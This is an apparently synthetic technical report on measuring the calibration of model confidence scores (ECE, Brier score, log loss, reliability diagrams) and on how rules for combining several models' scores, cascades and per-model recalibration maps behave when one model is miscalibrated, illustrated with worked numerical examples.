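# Calibrating and Combining Confidence Scores from Independently Trained Models

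## Confidence scores, calibration and how each is measured

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that a predictive model attaches to an answer, meant to express how likely the answer is to be right. When several models judge the same case, someone must combine their answers and scores into one decision. This is difficult because the same score can mean different things coming from different models. The problem is an old one in weather forecasting, where people were checking stated chances of rain against actual rain by 1920. Machine learning researchers have returned to it because running many models on the same case is now inexpensive.

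In this report, an agent is a model or a person, and the coordinator is whatever collects the agents' outputs and decides. Agents are independently trained if they come from separate training runs with no shared objective.

Suppose three agents assess one patient for pneumonia. A neural network reads the X-ray and returns 0.9. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, uses the blood tests and returns 1.7. A language model reads the doctor's notes and outputs "yes" with 85% confidence. The coordinator has only these three outputs. It can't average them because 1.7 isn't a probability, and 0.9 and 85% may not be on the same scale either.

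### Where the scores come from

The last layer of a neural classifier produces one raw number per class. The softmax function exponentiates these numbers and divides each by their total. The results are positive and add up to 1, as probabilities do, but softmax does not ensure that they match how often the network is right. A support vector machine's score, such as 1.7, is even less like a probability. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2023) explain in *Classifier calibration* that it is a signed distance from the boundary between two classes, and that the loss used in training does not optimise probabilities.

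A language model's confidence can be measured from the probabilities it assigns to the words (tokens) of its answer, or from a percentage it states when asked. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, note that companies selling access to their models often withhold token probabilities, so the stated percentage is often the only score available. It can be a poor signal of whether an answer is right. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, while the spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the problem to the network's internal representations, where the direction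 that encodes likely accuracy is almost perpendicular to the one that drives the stated percentage.

Even when two models produce the same kind of score, a given value rarely means the same thing for both. Part of the reason is the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Some popular choices, such as label smoothing, deliberately discourage extreme scores. Others are minimised only when the scores equal the true probabilities, but even these don't guarantee calibrated scores. The calibration review by appliedAI reports that, past a certain point in training, a network's accuracy on new data keeps improving while its scores drift away from observed frequencies, and that no solid theory explains why.

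Design and training recipe matter too. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. ConvNeXt, a recent network, was right on 86.2% of images, and its confidence missed its accuracy by 9.4 percentage points on average. The older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8%, with an average miss of 3.8 points. The direction differed as well: scores from the recent networks ran too low, while those from older ones typically ran too high. (The recent networks also had heavier pretraining, so architecture can't take all the credit or blame.)

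What a score means also depends on the base rate, the share of cases in a population that belong to the class in question. Silva Filho and colleagues calculate that if an agent trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients is used in a clinic where the sick outnumber the healthy four to one, the sensible cut-off for calling a patient sick drops from 0.5 to 0.2. In that clinic, a score of 0.2 from this agent means the patient is as likely to be sick as healthy.

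An agent's miscalibration can also vary with the difficulty of the test. Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that language models were most overconfident on hard tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones.

### What calibration means

Let p be the score an agent gives to a class, and let Y be 1 if the case belongs to that class and 0 if not. The agent is calibrated if

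E[Y | p] = p

for every value of p it produces. In words: gather all the cases that received 0.7, and 70% of them should turn out to belong to the class. An overconfident agent gives probabilities too extreme for how often it is right, an underconfident one probabilities not extreme enough.

This test requires many forecasts, because a single one can't pass or fail it. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a set of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. Fifteen of them gave a chance of rain between 40 and 49%, and it rained on eight of those occasions, or 53%, so these forecasts were slightly too low.

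With more than two classes, calibration can be defined in three ways. Top-answer calibration tests only the class the agent scores highest. Among cases where that score is 0.7, the class should be correct 70% of the time. Per-class calibration applies the same test to each class separately, whether or not it scored highest. Full calibration, the strictest definition, requires that among cases given the same list of probabilities, each class is correct as often as its probability states. It implies the other two.

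An agent's probabilities can be calibrated for every class without being calibrated for its top answers. Silva Filho and colleagues give an example with forty cases and three classes. One class receives a probability of 0.4 in twenty cases and is the true class in eight of them, so it is calibrated at that value. But it is the true class in only three of the ten cases where it is the top answer, and in five of the ten where another class leads with 0.6, so the two errors cancel. Over all the cases where the top answer scored 0.4, the agent is right 35% of the time. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, state more generally that neither top-answer nor per-class calibration implies the other, except with two classes. A coordinator that compares agents' probabilities class by class therefore learns little from knowing only that their top answers are calibrated.

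### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

The standard check for calibration is the reliability diagram. It groups cases into bins of similar confidence and plots the share of right answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the confidence scores are too high.

Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number: take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignore its sign, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. Say an agent, A, gives ten answers at 0.9, of which six are right, and ten at 0.6, of which six are also right. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, each bin holds half the cases, and so

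ECE = ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0 = 0.15.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If nine of the answers at 0.6 had been right instead of six, two bins would give gaps of 0.3 each and an ECE of 0.3. A single bin holding all twenty answers would give an ECE of zero, because average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.75. The choice of bins also matters with real data. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) drew reliability diagrams for one set of rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and the three diagrams differed drastically.

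Adding more bins doesn't solve the problem, because each bin then holds fewer cases. Over ten answers, an agent perfectly calibrated at 0.6 will show an average gap of about 0.12 between confidence and accuracy by chance alone. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (Kipnis, 2026) quantifies the trade-off for forecasts of continuous quantities. In an example with 5,000 test cases and errors that alternate rapidly along the scale, a handful of bins averages the errors out, while more than about 300 leaves too few cases in each to detect the errors reliably.

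If scores can take any value, hardly any two cases share the same score, so the outcome frequency at a single score can't be observed directly. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) adapts a proof that no method can reliably estimate the squared version of ECE without assumptions about how smoothly the error varies. For an agent with scores around 0.5, any estimator will be off by at least 0.125 on average on some data source, however many cases it uses. The paper's alternative measure sorts the cases by score, multiplies each case's error by its neighbour's, and averages the products. Products of random errors tend to cancel out, while systematic error shifts neighbouring cases in the same direction and makes the average positive. On average, the measure never exceeds the true squared error, so a clearly positive value is good evidence of miscalibration,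 but a small value can still miss error that varies sharply with the score.

### Brier score, log loss and discrimination

Some measures avoid bins by scoring each forecast individually. The Brier score is the squared distance between forecast and outcome, (p − y)², averaged over cases. Log loss is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Lower values are better for both measures.

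Their merit is that they reward honest probabilities. If the true chance of an event is q and an agent reports p, its expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The agent controls only the (p − q)² term of its expected Brier score, and that term is zero when it reports its true belief q. Someone who believes 0.6 but reports 0.9 raises their expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.33 under the Brier score and from 0.67 to 0.98 under log loss. Both scores are proper, meaning that reporting one's true belief minimizes the expected penalty. Absolute error, |p − y|, is not proper. Under it, someone who believes 0.6 does best by reporting 1, which has an expected penalty of 0.4, compared with 0.48 for reporting 0.6.

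The Brier score and log loss differ in how heavily they penalize confident errors. The Brier score for a wrong answer is at most 1. Log loss is 4.6 for a wrong answer given with 0.99 confidence, 6.9 at 0.999 and infinite at 1, so a single error can give an otherwise accurate model a poor average score.

Calibration is only part of what such a score picks up. Dimitriadis and colleagues write the average of any proper score as

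miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

For the Brier score, miscalibration is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the frequency observed at that probability. Discrimination is how widely those frequencies vary around the overall rate, which shows how well the scores separate the cases. Uncertainty, which no agent can change, is the Brier score from always forecasting the overall rate.

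The table compares Agent A from the ECE example with two other agents. Like A, Agent B gives ten answers a score of 0.9 and ten a score of 0.6, but nine of its answers at 0.9 are right and only three of those at 0.6 are. Agent C gives every answer a score of 0.6. All three agents get twelve of their twenty answers right. The last row shows AUROC, another common measure of discrimination, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

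| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Miscalibration | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.285 | 0.195 | 0.24 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.5 |

Agent C is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless. It is like a doctor who tells every patient that 10% of people have the disease, which is true but doesn't help decide whom to treat. C has a much lower ECE than B, yet only B's scores help a coordinator decide which answers to trust. A's scores don't help with this either, although A has the same ECE and accuracy as B.

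The split also shows what recalibration can do. A calibration map is a function that replaces each raw score with the frequency observed at that score. It would change B's 0.6 to 0.3 and cut B's Brier score to 0.15. Recalibrating A in the same way would change both its scores to 0.6, making its output identical to C's.

Real models also show this split between calibration and ranking ability, sometimes starkly. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of solving 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis and then attempt them. Its average estimate was 0.617, but it solved only nine, or 0.103. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 0.5 every time. A constant estimate of 0.103, the success rate known only afterward, would have scored about 0.093.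 The AUROC was nevertheless 0.714, and the 17 problems the model rated at 0.75 or higher included four of the nine it solved. This estimate of ranking ability is uncertain because it rests on only nine successes, and the list included only problems the model had rated at 0.5 or higher. Still, the scores would have helped someone choose which conjectures to try, though multiplying them by the value of a proof would have greatly overestimated the expected value of an attempt.

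The Brier score reflects discrimination as well as calibration, so it is a poor measure of calibration alone, though people often use it as one. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ranked 15 language models by the Brier score of their stated percentages on 200 multiple-choice questions. Scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.367, and five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. They conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, and that Claude Opus 4.6 was. But both models scored 0.103 to three decimals, and better discrimination would lower a model's Brier score even if its calibration stayed the same. Their separate comparison of average confidence with accuracy is more informative about calibration, and it shows that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

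### Log-odds, and training apart versus erring apart

Probability is an awkward scale for combining evidence. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the chance of being wrong, while an equal step from 0.5 to 0.51 barely changes it. Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), correct for this. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.2 and 0.99 becomes 4.6, so going from 0.9 to 0.99 takes about as much evidence as going from 0.5 to 0.92.

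Log-odds are useful because each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds under Bayes' rule, and so adds to the log-odds. A change of base rate also adds the same amount to every score's log-odds. Moving the agent trained on balanced classes to the four-to-one clinic, for example, adds ln 4, about 1.4, which raises a confidence of 0.2 to 0.5.

Adding log-odds is valid only if the agents' evidence is independent given the true answer. With a base rate of one half, two calibrated agents that both report 0.8 justify a combined confidence of 0.94 if their evidence is independent, but only 0.8 if one agent is a copy of the other. The coordinator can't tell from the two scores alone which case applies.

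Independent training does not guarantee independent errors. Agents built by rival companies may have learned from much the same text, and some cases are hard for everybody. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two agents both accept a false claim as

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)),

where e₁ and e₂ are their error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent agents share an error on 0.5% of false claims. A correlation of 0.25, roughly what they measured between the text answers of pairs of language models, raises that to about 2.1%. The ceiling is 5%, where every error of the better agent is also an error of the other.

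Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong options would give a third. Some of this extra agreement is expected because some wrong options are more plausible than others, but it misleads a coordinator just as badly. More accurate models shared more errors, even after accounting for a shared developer. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting because a surprising event makes all reasonable forecasters wrong at once.

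Choosing agents from different model families seems to do little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activations, mixing families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different method of reading the activations, this share rose slightly.

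## How one agent's wrong confidence changes the joint decision

Three new agents, again called A, B and C, must choose between two equally common classes, X and Y. A picks X with a confidence of 0.95, while B and C both pick Y with a confidence of 0.7. B and C are calibrated, so each is right 70% of the time. A is overconfident and is right only 60% of the time. We assume that the agents' errors are independent to keep the arithmetic simple. The coordinator sees the answers and the scores, but doesn't know how often each agent is right.

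### Four combination rules

The simplest rule is to follow the most confident agent. *LENS* (2025) uses it to choose among the answers of five language models. In the example, this rule selects X based only on A's answer.

In a confidence-weighted vote, each agent adds its confidence to the total for its answer, and the answer with the largest total wins. If two agents choose Y with confidence 0.7 each and one chooses X with confidence 0.95, Y wins by 1.4 to 0.95. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) defines the rule this way for panels of language models that grade answers. Psychologists use almost the same name for a vote weighted by log-odds, which behaves very differently and amounts to the log-odds pool below.

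A linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities that the agents give to a class:

P(X) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃, with weights that add up to 1.

If one agent picks X at 0.95 and two pick Y at 0.7, the two that pick Y each give X a probability of 0.3. With equal weights, P(X) is (0.95 + 0.3 + 0.3)/3 = 0.52, so X wins narrowly.

A log-odds pool multiplies each agent's log-odds by a weight, adds the results and converts the total to a probability. When the agents' evidence is independent and the base rate is one half, the correct weight for a calibrated agent is 1. Agent A contributes 2.94 in favour of X, and agents B and C contribute 0.85 each against it. The total is 1.25, or a probability of 0.78 for X.

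The table compares these results with what happens once someone corrects A's score to 0.6.

| Rule | A at 0.95 | A corrected to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the most confident agent | X (0.95) | Y (0.7) |
| Confidence-weighted vote | Y (1.4 to 0.95) | Y (1.4 to 0.6) |
| Linear pool, equal weights | X (0.52) | Y (0.60) |
| Log-odds pool, weights of 1 | X (0.78) | Y (0.78) |

Y is the better choice. The chance that A is wrong while B and C are right is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.196, and the chance of the reverse is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.054. So when the agents split this way, B and C are right 0.196/0.25 = 78% of the time. The log-odds pool gives exactly this figure for Y once A's score is correct. Before the correction, it gave a probability of about 78% to A's class instead.

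This split occurs in a quarter of all cases. If the agents always report these same confidences, A's score is high enough to decide every case under three of the four rules, and the group is right 60% of the time. The coordinator would do better to ask B alone. After A's confidence is corrected, both pools are right 74% of the time. A still helps, because it settles the cases where B and C disagree.

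### How an error passes through each rule

When the coordinator follows the most confident agent, an error in one agent's score affects the joint decision only if it changes which agent has the highest score. The rule also selects for overstatement, because an agent is more likely to have the highest score when it has overstated its confidence. Suppose ten agents are each right 70% of the time, and their stated confidences scatter around 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten will average about 0.85, but the agent that reports it is still right only 70% of the time. With three agents the average would be about 0.78, so the overstatement grows as agents are added. If the less accurate agents also overstate most, the rule reduces accuracy as well.

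A confidence-weighted vote limits the effect of one agent's overconfidence. With two classes, an agent's confidence in its own answer lies between 0.5 and 1, so one agent cannot outvote two others that agree, however much it overstates its confidence. This is the only reason the vote gets the example right. The rule does not detect that A is overconfident, and it would discount A just as heavily if A's 0.95 were accurate.

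Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2020), in *Group Decisions Based on Confidence Weighted Majority Voting*, give an example where adding raw confidences is a mistake. One student is 76% sure that a suspect is innocent, and two others are each 51% sure of guilt. The sums favor guilt by 1.02 to 0.76. But if the confidences are accurate and the students judged independently, the log-odds are 1.15 for innocence and 0.08 for guilt, so the probability of innocence is 75%. In their experiment with seven groups of three people, real discussions were as accurate as log-odds weighting, although the groups weighted their members somewhat more equally than the formula does.

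The vote's protection against A's error also depends on the correct agents giving the same answer. When there are many possible answers, two calibrated agents may choose different ones, and A's score of 0.95 then outweighs each of their scores individually.

In a linear pool, an agent's error changes the combined probability in proportion to the agent's weight. A overstates its confidence by 0.35 and has a weight of one third, so it raises P(X) by 0.12, from 0.40 to 0.52, which is enough to change the winner. Even if A had reported the maximum confidence of 1 instead of 0.95, P(X) would have risen by less than 0.02 more.

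The ceiling applies to one agent, so several bad agents can still dominate the average. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) tested this by adding artificial experts to panels of real language models. One panel had three real models and five artificial experts, and the corrupted experts were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. Equal averaging answered 67% of the economics questions correctly, and a simple majority vote answered 72%. Weighting each expert by its record on practice questions from the same subject raised accuracy to 89%, so the panel still contained the information needed to answer most of the questions.

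In a log-odds pool, an agent whose log-odds are doubled counts as two agents. A's accuracy of 60% justifies log-odds of 0.41, but its score of 0.95 supplies 2.94. A therefore counts as about seven independent agents that are each right 60% of the time and all happen to agree. (A weight of 0.14 on A would undo this, so weights in a log-odds pool can double as corrections for overconfidence.)

When log-odds are added, one agent's influence on the total has no upper limit. A small error in a probability p changes its log-odds by about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much, which is a factor of 4 at 0.5, 21 at 0.95 and 1,000 at 0.999. If A had reported 0.999 instead of 0.95, the linear pool would have moved by 0.016, but the log-odds total would have moved by almost 4, more than four agents at 0.7 contribute together. At a score of exactly 1 the log-odds are infinite, and no amount of contrary evidence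 can outweigh them. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) describes a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that reported a confidence of 1.0 despite failing nearly half the time.

### Averaging against multiplying

*On Combining Classifiers* (Kittler, Hatef and colleagues, 1998) works out this difference for any number of classes by comparing a sum rule, which averages the agents' probabilities for each class, with a product rule, which multiplies them. With two equally common classes, the product rule gives the same decision as a log-odds pool with weights of 1.

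Let pᵢ be the correct probability for a class given agent i's evidence, and let eᵢ be the error in what the agent reports. If the errors are small, the product for that class is off by a factor of

1 + Σ(eᵢ/pᵢ),

and the sum is off by a factor of

1 + (Σeᵢ)/(Σpᵢ).

The product rule divides each agent's error by the probability that agent should have reported, which enlarges the error because the probability is below 1. The sum rule divides the total error by the total probability, which is usually above 1 for the leading class. Suppose four agents should give the right class probabilities of 0.05, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, but the first reports 0.01. The product falls by 80% and the sum by 1.5%. The formula for the product assumes that errors are much smaller than the probabilities, which Kittler and colleagues concede is a strong assumption. The product rule is still sensitive to larger errors,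 though, since a single zero eliminates a class.

In their experiment with handwritten digits, four classifiers had accuracies between 90.9% and 94.8%. The sum rule reached 98.1%, while the product rule reached only 84.7%, worse than any of the four classifiers. The paper lists twenty digits that the best single classifier misclassified and the sum rule classified correctly. For fifteen of them, that classifier had given the true class a probability of 0.00. A max rule scores each class by the highest probability any classifier gives it, which resembles following the most confident agent. It reached 93.9%, also below the best classifier.

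The sum rule's success was surprising because deriving it from Bayes' rule takes stronger assumptions than deriving the product rule. Kittler and colleagues suggest that its tolerance of errors explains at least part of this success. But when all three scores in the A, B, C example are correct, the linear pool puts Y at only 0.60, while the evidence justifies 0.78. The choice between the pools therefore depends largely on how far the coordinator can trust the scores, because multiplying makes better use of accurate scores, while averaging does less harm with inaccurate ones.

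### Shared distortions and distortions that differ by agent

Suppose all the agents, rather than just one, distort their scores in the same way, for example by doubling their log-odds. A 0.6 becomes 0.69, a 0.7 becomes 0.84 and a 0.8 becomes 0.94. The order of the scores doesn't change, so the same agent is still the most confident. The winner under the log-odds pool also stays the same, because the total doubles without changing sign.

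A distortion shared by all the agents makes any fixed threshold unreliable. In the corrected example, the log-odds pool gives Y a probability of 0.78. If all three agents doubled their log-odds, it would give 0.93. A coordinator that acts without human review above 0.9 would then act on a decision that is wrong more than a fifth of the time. A linear pool is a little less safe, because even a shared distortion can change which answer wins. One agent at 0.8 narrowly beats two opponents at 0.64, but loses to them once all three double their log-odds.

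The same reasoning applies to a single model's scores over many cases. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured an ECE of 0.26 for an image classifier's raw scores, yet its accuracy rose consistently with its confidence. The raw scores could therefore be used to decide which of its answers to check first, but not to compare its confidence with another model's.

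Distortions that differ by agent also make the ranking unreliable. A's 0.95 should rank below B's 0.7, but the scores alone don't show this. In the worst case, differences between agents outweigh all other variation in the scores. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier language models on a task about judging an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Average confidence, however, differed greatly and reliably between models. A coordinator that followed the most confident model on this task would mostly have picked the same model regardless of the case.

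The influence of more confident models on the joint decision is a problem when they are less accurate than the others, as they were on at least one set of tasks. *MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026) analysed programs that 18 language models wrote for 144 hard tasks from BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Each model stated its confidence from 0 to 100, and automated tests determined whether its program worked. Models with higher mean confidence tended to have lower pass rates, with a correlation of −0.692 (95% interval −0.759 to −0.514).

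Armstrong also compared the models task by task, using every pair in which one program passed and the other failed. Picking the more confident model gave the working program 42.37% of the time (interval 38.99% to 45.58%), compared with 50% for a coin toss. A confidence-weighted vote offers little protection against this, because it counts two programs as the same answer only if their code is practically identical.

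The finding is less certain for the nine models that ran in the cloud. Their correlation was still negative, at −0.574, but the more confident model of a pair was right 45.73% of the time, and the interval from 40.07% to 51.43% includes chance. The other nine ran locally in compressed form, but the study didn't vary compression, model ability and type of task separately, so its results don't show which of these caused the inversion. The intervals also describe only these models and tasks, and a different pool might behave differently. Reversing the rule and trusting the least confident model would therefore be rash. Correcting each model's scores from its own record, as MARGIN does, is safer.

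### When a threshold or a later agent acts on the score

A wrong confidence score can do harm even when it doesn't change the group's answer, if a later step relies on the score. The most common example is a cascade, in which a cheap model answers first and passes the question to a more expensive model if its confidence falls below a threshold. Overconfidence in the cheap model lets wrong answers through, while underconfidence wastes money on questions the cheap model would have got right.

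Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration*, put a limit on the first kind of harm. If the threshold is τ, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is ε, and the cascade accepts a share q of the cheap model's answers, then the accuracy of the accepted answers is at least

τ − ε/q.

With a confidence threshold of 0.9 and an average calibration error of 0.05, a cascade that accepts half the answers is guaranteed at least 80% accuracy on them. If it accepts only a tenth, the guarantee drops to 40%, because all of the calibration error could fall on those few answers. A low average calibration error therefore guarantees little about the accepted answers when a strict threshold lets few through.

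Zhang and colleagues also compare the cascade with an ideal one that uses the first model's true accuracy at every score. The two cascades choose differently only when the score and the true accuracy fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and the loss is then at most the difference between the score and the accuracy. Averaged over all cases, the loss is at most ε. The basic proof assumes that the second model does equally well whatever the first model's confidence was. This will often be false, since the same cases tend to be hard for both models. An appendix extends the analysis to that situation.

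A useful cascade needs more than calibrated confidence. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested cascades for educational scoring, each with a small and a large model from the same family. The Claude cascade cut costs by 76% compared with always using the large model. The Gemini cascade remained measurably worse than its large model alone, by 0.026 on kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. The paper attributes this to the small Gemini model's poor calibration, but also describes the model's confidence as uninformative for deciding which cases to pass on. If so, the problem is poor discrimination between correct and incorrect scores, which recalibration can't fix.

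The training method proposed in *The Illusion of Certainty* made a small model underconfident. It lowered the model's average confidence from 1.0 to about 0.3, but the model was right about 58% of the time, so its confidence was about 28 points too low. The paper presents the lower scores as a faithful and usable signal for a cascade, but at many thresholds the cascade would send nearly everything to the large model. The paper leaves testing such a cascade to future work.

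The same thing happens when another agent acts on a combined score. In the uncorrected example, the log-odds pool gives X a probability of 0.78. Suppose a fourth agent, D, receives that figure and has independent, accurate evidence that favours Y with a probability of 0.75. Adding the log-odds leaves X ahead at 0.54, so D abandons its own correct judgement. If A's score had been corrected, the total would have favoured Y at 0.92. D can't detect the problem from the number it receives, because agents that all mildly favoured X could also have produced 0.78.

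Often the later agent receives no confidence score. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) uses "confidence laundering" to mean handing off a decision without any sign of how fragile it was. A plan or a line of code looks the same whether the agent that produced it was certain or nearly guessing. The paper proposes passing along a signal taken from that agent's internal state, and argues that another confidence score won't fix the problem.

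*PropUQ-MAS* (2026) estimates how much risk an agent inherits from agents upstream. It counts an agent's output as wrong if the agent makes its own mistake or accepts one from upstream. Suppose an agent makes its own mistakes 10% of the time, gets messages from two others that are each wrong 20% of the time, and accepts half of the errors it receives. Each upstream agent then adds a 10% chance of an accepted error, so if these events are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 27%. If the two upstream agents are overconfident and report a risk of only 2%, the calculation gives 12%. This understates the receiving agent's risk by more than half, and the error carries into the calculation for every agent after it.

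In this calculation, an upstream error can only increase the risk downstream. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) drops that restriction. Each incoming message separately adjusts the log-odds that the receiver is wrong, by an amount that depends on whether the message was correct. The method can therefore represent a receiver that notices a mistake and corrects it.

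## Calibrating each agent separately to a common scale

In the example with agents A, B and C, replacing A's score of 0.95 with 0.6 raised the accuracy of both pools from 60% to 74%. Making that correction requires measuring how often A is right when it reports 0.95. The usual approach is to measure and correct each agent separately, before its scores reach the coordinator.

The agent's owner runs it on a calibration set, which consists of labelled cases that the agent did not see in training, and records each score and whether the answer was right. The owner then fits a calibration map from scores to observed accuracy and freezes it. Every new score goes through the map, and the agent shares only the result. The calibration set excludes training cases because a model is usually more accurate on them than on new cases, so a map fitted to them would overstate the agent's accuracy on new cases.

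Calibrating an agent separately requires access only to its outputs, so it works even when the model's internals are secret. Adding a tenth agent requires fitting one more map, without changing the other nine. There is also no need to collect cases that every agent has answered.

### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and the Kumaraswamy map

Temperature scaling divides a classifier's raw number for each class, z, by a constant T before applying softmax:

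pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

The owner picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on the calibration set. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. If only the agent's probabilities are available, the owner can use their logarithms in place of z. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that this simple method was, surprisingly, often the most effective for neural networks.

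With two classes, temperature scaling divides the log-odds by T. Lowering A's confidence from 0.95 to 0.6 requires a T of about 7.3, which has the same effect as giving A a weight of 0.14 in the log-odds pool.

Temperature scaling needs less data than the other maps because it fits only one number. But it can't change which answer the agent scores highest, and with two classes it always leaves 0.5 at 0.5. It therefore can't correct an agent that gives the positive class 0.5 in cases where that class is true only 30% of the time. If the agent gets every case in a small calibration set right, the best fit also makes it fully confident in every answer. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) adds smoothing to prevent this.

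Platt scaling has two parameters, a slope w and an offset b:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ws + b))).

John Platt designed this formula for support vector machines, whose scores can be any number. If the fit for the blood-test model in the pneumonia example gives w = 1.2 and b = −0.5, the model's score of 1.7 becomes 0.82, which the coordinator can compare with the other agents' scores. The formula is exactly right if the scores within each class follow bell curves of equal width. If the widths differ, the correct map also needs a squared term, and Berta and colleagues found that adding one improved calibration in their experiments on two-class problems.

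For an agent that already gives probabilities, the natural input to Platt scaling is the log-odds of the score:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w ln(s/(1 − s)) + b.

Temperature scaling is the version with b = 0 and w = 1/T.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Multi-Agent Perception Framework*, rejected Platt scaling for their group of self-driving cars and used the Kumaraswamy map instead:

c(s) = 1 − (1 − sᵃ)ᵇ, with a and b above 0.

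This map never reverses the order of two scores, and it keeps 0 at 0 and 1 at 1. When a = b = 1, it leaves every score unchanged. Xu and colleagues object that Platt scaling can't leave an already calibrated score unchanged, can't produce the curve that corrects typical overconfidence, and doesn't naturally map the range from 0 to 1 onto itself.

All three objections apply to the formula in their paper, which takes the raw score as its input. The table gives an example of each version.

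| Score before the map | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt on raw scores (w = 2, b = 0) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Platt on log-odds (w = 0.5, b = 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Kumaraswamy (a = b = 0.4) | 0 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 1 |

The paper defines temperature scaling as the case where b = 0 on raw scores, but then the output can never fall below 0.5. If a detector's score for a shadow being a car were 10%, the scaled score would be 55%. None of the objections holds when the scaling is applied to log-odds. Setting w = 1 and b = 0 then leaves the scores unchanged, and a w between 0 and 1 corrects overconfidence in much the same way as the Kumaraswamy map. Silva Filho and colleagues also recommend converting probabilities to log-odds before applying Platt scaling.

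The criticism still matters in practice because scikit-learn, a popular software library, applies Platt scaling directly to probabilities. Xu and colleagues report that the Kumaraswamy map beat both temperature and Platt scaling in their tests. But if they ran those two methods as the paper defines them, the comparison doesn't show that the Kumaraswamy map would beat the log-odds versions.

The Kumaraswamy map and both log-odds methods cannot lower a score of exactly 1 unless the owner first replaces it with a slightly smaller value. A map that can move the endpoints is better for agents that often output complete certainty, such as the small language model in *The Illusion of Certainty*.

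### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Histogram binning divides the scores into bins and replaces every score in a bin with the share of right answers observed there. It can correct errors of any shape, even when an agent is less accurate at a score of 0.8 than at 0.6. But it estimates each bin's value from that bin's cases alone, so it needs many labelled cases. If the true share is 70%, the estimate has a standard error of 0.09 with 25 cases and 0.05 with 100. Filling ten bins with 100 cases each takes 1,000 labelled cases, or more if most scores fall in a few bins.

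Binning also discards information. If one bin runs from 0.8 to 0.9, scores of 0.81 and 0.89 get the same calibrated value, while 0.79 and 0.81 may get very different ones. If a coordinator picks the most confident agent, there would then be more ties, and a tiny change in a raw score could change which agent it picks.

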